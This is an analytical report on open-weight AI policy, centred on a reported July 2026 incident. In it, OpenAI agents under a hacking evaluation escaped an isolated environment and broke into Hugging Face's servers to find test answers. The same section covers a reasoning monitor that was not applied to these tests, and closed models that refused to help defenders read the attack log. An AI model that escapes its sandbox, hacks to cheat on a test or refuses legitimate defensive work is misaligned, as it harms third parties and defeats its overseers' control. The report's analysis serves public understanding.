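The NTIA published its conclusions in July 2024. It adopted the marginal-risk approach and found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights then or to rule out restrictions later. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act if the risks grew. Hugging Face avoided the restrictions it feared, but the agency did not endorse the view that open models are safer.

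The EU chose a two-level system much like the one the joint paper had proposed. According to Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, developers of open-source general-purpose models are exempt from some duties unless their model poses a systemic risk. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025. Developers of ordinary open models don't have to produce much of the required technical documentation, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

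The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure that Hugging Face had criticised. Developers of such models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and reduce the risks they find. The EU thus accepted the argument for testing the most capable open models, but did not ban their release. Regulators can also designate models below the threshold as systemic risks, a case-by-case power that Hugging Face had praised in its comments to the NTIA.

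The Trump administration was more favourable to open models. Its Action Plan of 23 July 2025 has a section on encouraging open-source and open-weight AI, according to the Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source*. The administration promised researchers better access to computing power, as Hugging Face had asked, and left developers to decide whether to publish their weights. It also wanted federal experts to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, but it did not make their release depend on the results.

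## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and the dispute that followed

On the weekend of 11 July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. (An agent is a language model connected to tools so that it can take a long series of actions without a person directing each one.) OpenAI was running the agents in an internal test and did not yet know what they were doing. Delangue used the break-in to make a new argument, that people need open models to defend themselves. His opponents thought it showed what anyone with an open model might soon be able to do.

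### What happened

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. It had switched off some of the safeguards on its public service to find the limit of the models' abilities. The models were supposed to stay in an environment cut off from the internet, but they got out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the exercises, and broke in to look for them without being told to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributed most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, played a smaller part.

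Hugging Face detected the intruder before OpenAI did. On 16 July it announced that an unknown party's agents had gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials, and that it had found no tampering with the public models on its platform. It had already removed the intruder and told law enforcement.

The two companies took four more days to realise that they were investigating the same incident. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials that OpenAI had found, and Hugging Face replied that it had already done so. OpenAI publicly admitted its role on 21 July.

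OpenAI could have known sooner. One of its teams had seen agents getting onto the internet in late May, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand how serious this was. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning, but had not applied it to these tests. It later calculated that the system's current version would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

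### What the Chinese model did

News reports disagree about how Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, wrote that the company could detect the intrusion only with the model's help. But according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's ordinary monitoring had already flagged the break-in. That monitoring uses a language model, which the company did not name, to sort real warnings from noise.

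After the break-in, Hugging Face's staff needed to work out what the intruder had done. They first gave a log of more than 17,000 events to closed models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Claude Fable. The log was full of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines. It reconstructed the order of events, listed the credentials the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face said this took hours when it would normally take days.

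Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help investigate the break-in, but no one has shown that the model discovered it. Delangue told CBS that "we defended ourselves with an open model", which is right in that a company has to know what an intruder took before it can be sure the intrusion is over. His statement does not mean that Hugging Face would have missed the attack without the model.

He also said in that interview, published as CBS News' *Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue on "Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan"* (2026), that the company had used Nvidia's modified version of the Chinese model. The disclosure names Zhipu's original model instead. In either case, a Chinese company had trained the model, and an American company could run it without sending anything to China.

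### Whether defenders need their own models

Delangue told Fortune (2026) that relying on the leading closed models during an attack is dangerous because they may refuse to look at malicious code. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, agreed that the models' safeguards had "impaired defensive security". Hugging Face had been more careful in its disclosure, writing that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and have it ready before they need it.

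That is sensible advice. Besides avoiding refusals, Hugging Face kept the log and the credentials in it on its own computers. Having just lost control of those credentials, the company had good reason not to send them to anyone else.

Vetted access is another way to deal with the refusals. The developer checks who a customer is, then lets approved defenders do security work that it blocks for everyone else. OpenAI has a scheme like this, Trusted Access for Cyber, and added Hugging Face to it after the break-in (OpenAI, 2026). Defenders in the scheme can use stronger models than any they could download, while OpenAI can still watch for abuse and close an account.

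But approval has to come before the attack, and Hugging Face did not have it when it was needed. The developer decides who qualifies, and a small firm or a foreign hospital may not. Approved users also still send their logs to the developer. That would have been especially awkward in July if Hugging Face had unknowingly sent its logs to OpenAI.

Running a large model requires computing power and skilled staff. Hugging Face rents out computing power and employs people who know how to operate large models, but many victims of an attack have neither the machines nor the staff. Vetted access arranged in advance would probably help them more than model weights would, while a company like Hugging Face has reason to want both. The July case is therefore good evidence that open models are useful to some defenders, but weaker evidence that developers should publish their most capable ones, since GLM-5.2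 was already available and was good enough.

### The same abilities for attackers

People who worry about open models fear that these could soon be capable of a similar attack. According to Perrigo, the common view in July was that open models were three to six months behind the closed models that carried out the break-in. If so, models of similar ability would be free to download between October 2026 and January 2027. OpenAI also warned in August that open-source models would "soon reach comparable capabilities".

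OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face by accident, while trying to cheat on a test, and some of them refused to take part when they saw what the others were doing. A criminal who downloads such a model could train it not to refuse and direct it at a chosen victim. OpenAI was also able to shut down its research model, encrypt it and block even its own researchers from accessing it, which no developer can do once the weights are public.

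Attackers were using open models by the autumn. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, 2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The agency said they were using existing methods faster, more cheaply and more persistently, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

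This partly supports the warning. Lower costs create marginal risk even when the method is old, because an attacker who spends a tenth as much on each target can try ten times as many for the same money. But the agency did not describe criminals repeating what OpenAI's models did in July. The illegal resale also shows that keeping weights private does not keep every attacker out, although a developer can at least look for resold accounts and close them.

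Delangue accepts that attackers will have these tools, but argues that defenders will have them too. He told CNBC that "if the attacks become more sophisticated, the defense will get more sophisticated" (transcript in *Nvidia Founder & CEO Jensen Huang and Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue*, 2026). Huang added that far more people defend computers than attack them, and compared open models with Linux, the free operating system whose code anyone can inspect.

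Amodei believes the opposite, that attackers have a built-in advantage in both cyber and biological attacks, and this is the central disagreement about defender access. An attacker needs to find only one way in, while a defender has to close all of them and may take weeks to install a fix. But defenders know their own systems and can search their code for flaws before anyone attacks.

The July break-in is evidence for both sides. Hugging Face used a weaker model to deal with a stronger one, which suggests that defenders do not need a model quite as strong as the attacker's. But the agents had already reached private data and, by Delangue's own account, had taken about 17,000 actions over four and a half days.

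His argument also works much better for hacking than for biology. Software companies can release a fix overnight. If a model helps someone make a dangerous virus, giving the same model to hospitals does not protect their patients until a treatment has been developed, tested and manufactured.

### The open letter and Amodei's reply

The break-in came at a politically bad time for Hugging Face. Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models, and the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open models. Forlini (2026) reported that the administration wanted to prevent a crippling cyberattack and protect America's lead.

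On 24 July Nvidia and other companies published the open letter that Delangue signed, urging the government not to ban open-weight models. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were among the other signers. Three days later, dozens of companies led by Nvidia formed the Open Secure AI Alliance to build open-source AI tools for cyber defence. When it announced the alliance, Nvidia argued that defenders must be able to inspect, adapt and run AI on their own machines, and gave the Hugging Face case as its example.

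Anthropic joined neither effort. Amodei published his own statement, saying he would not support a ban. He wanted the government to test every model above a certain capability level before release, whether open or closed. Whether open models are riskier, he wrote, "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance".

This is a reasonable principle, but the same test could have very different results for open and closed models. Suppose one of each is equally good at hacking. The closed model's developer can tell the examiners about its filters, monitoring and ability to switch the model off. The open model's developer has little to offer except safeguards that users may be able to remove. If the examiners count safeguards, as they should, they may approve the closed model and reject the open one. Amodei's proposal could therefore keep the most capable open models off the market,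 even though it is not a ban. That would be justified if the tests found a serious danger, and it makes the choice of tests and examiners very important.

Delangue raised a different objection, telling CBS that preventing releases "doesn't really work" because the main model in the July attack had never been released. The government's existing policy, a review of up to 30 days before a model goes on the market, would not have covered that model. He is right that testing a model before release comes too late to prevent an accident inside the developer's own laboratory. But that is a reason to start testing and monitoring earlier, as Matheny had recommended to Congress in 2023, rather than to drop the pre-release test. Publishing the weights of OpenAI's research model would not have prevented the accident.

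When CBS asked about a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow dangerous models, Delangue did not endorse it. He proposed requiring companies to disclose cyberattacks by their agents. He also wanted the public to see the agents' traces, meaning the instructions engineers gave and each step the agents took, so outsiders could judge whether a person or a machine had made the mistake. He wanted such attacks to stay illegal and companies to be accountable for the agents they create.

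OpenAI did some of this voluntarily. In August it published a technical report and extracts from the agents' reasoning and messages. It also let METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, investigate the models' behaviour and publish their own findings. These disclosures taught the public a great deal about a closed model without releasing its weights. Delangue's proposal would make disclosure compulsory instead of leaving it to the company that caused the accident.

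### Asymmetry and licensing

At a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026, Delangue argued that the danger of AI comes from asymmetry, when a few firms have abilities that others lack. This strengthened his 2023 complaint about dominant companies by adding that unequal access leaves everyone else open to attack.

At the same meeting, Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, called for a licensing system, in which developers need official permission and can lose it. Depending on how governments wrote the rules, a licence could cover what a company does with a model before release, including tests like OpenAI's. Such a licence would address the July accident more directly than open release would.

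Licensing could also make the inequality worse. Large companies can afford lawyers and audits more easily than universities or volunteer groups can, which was Hugging Face's objection to the EU's first draft. A government could reduce this problem by licensing only the most capable models, though their developers are already mostly rich companies.

Open release does less to reduce asymmetry than Delangue suggests. Other people can use a released model, but they still need enormous computing power to train the next one. A company can also publish an older model and keep its best one to itself, which leaves it ahead of everyone else. Closing that gap entirely would require developers to publish their most capable models as soon as they had them, which is when the argument that open release adds little risk beyond what already exists is weakest.

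### The sale to Nvidia

On 3 September, less than three weeks before the Security Council meeting, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Delangue, who warns about power gathering in a few companies, was selling his own to one of the most powerful of them. Huang calls Nvidia the largest AI computing platform in the world, and both open and closed developers depend on its chips.

This contrasts with his earlier position. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face had turned down $500 million from Nvidia the previous year, reportedly because it did not want a single dominant investor. In July 2026, the summary of the interview *Hugging Face's CEO on Open Source AI* (Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026) gave his view that competition, "not consolidation", was essential to the industry's future.

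Delangue told CNBC that he had approached Huang himself. He said he had come to think over the summer that open-source AI was at a turning point and needed more money, scale and visibility. He had seen from the break-in how important open models were, and from the open letter that Nvidia shared his aims. He and his two co-founders would stay and run Hugging Face as an "independently neutral platform" inside Nvidia. Huang said there had been other bidders.

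Huang promised that the platform would stay open to models from every developer, and that users could choose their own software, cloud provider and chips without having to use Nvidia's hardware. Concern about neutrality had been growing before the companies confirmed the deal, as TechSpot's *Nvidia closes in on $12.9 billion Hugging Face acquisition* (2026) noted in August. Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026) found most of the promises in Nvidia's filing with the securities regulator, but not the one about hardware, which is supported only by Huang's statement.

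Jensen Huang's promise about the platform's future became less certain in November, when he left as Nvidia's chief executive. Le Monde Informatique's *Hugging Face défend l’IA open source après le départ de Jensen Huang* (2026) reported that Delangue responded by restating his commitment to open source. Huang returned to the job within about two weeks, but such a promise should not depend on who runs Nvidia.

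Nvidia has a business reason to keep its promises. Huang told CNBC that cloud companies bring in only half of Nvidia's revenue and that open models largely drive the other half. Nvidia can sell more chips when more organisations run their own models, so closing the platform to other developers' models would hurt its sales. It has less reason to be fair to rival chipmakers. It could favour its own hardware without banning theirs, for instance by making models run a little faster or install more easily on Nvidia chips.

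Users also have some protection, because a model cannot be recalled once it has been openly released. Critics of open release worry about this, but it limits what Nvidia could take away. Private models are more exposed, since Nvidia will own Hugging Face, which stores them for Nvidia's competitors.

The sale also strengthens the objection that Delangue profits from his argument. According to Gould, King and Metz in *Nvidia buys AI platform Hugging Face for $US13 billion*, the price includes up to $1 billion in Nvidia shares to keep Hugging Face's employees, so many of them will have a personal stake in the chipmaker's success. Delangue answers that Nvidia was the best home for the mission and will help Hugging Face reach 100 million people who build AI. That explains how the sale could spread open models more widely, but not why concentration is dangerous in companies that train models and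 acceptable in the company that sells them their chips.

This weakens Delangue's claim to speak for a more equal distribution of power, but it doesn't make him wrong about defenders, who could use GLM-5.2 whoever owned the site they got it from. CBS News still described the purchase as in progress on 6 December. Inside the Suits expects it to close in the first half of 2027 and proposes checking a year later whether people can still upload, download and run models built for AMD or Intel chips on equal terms.
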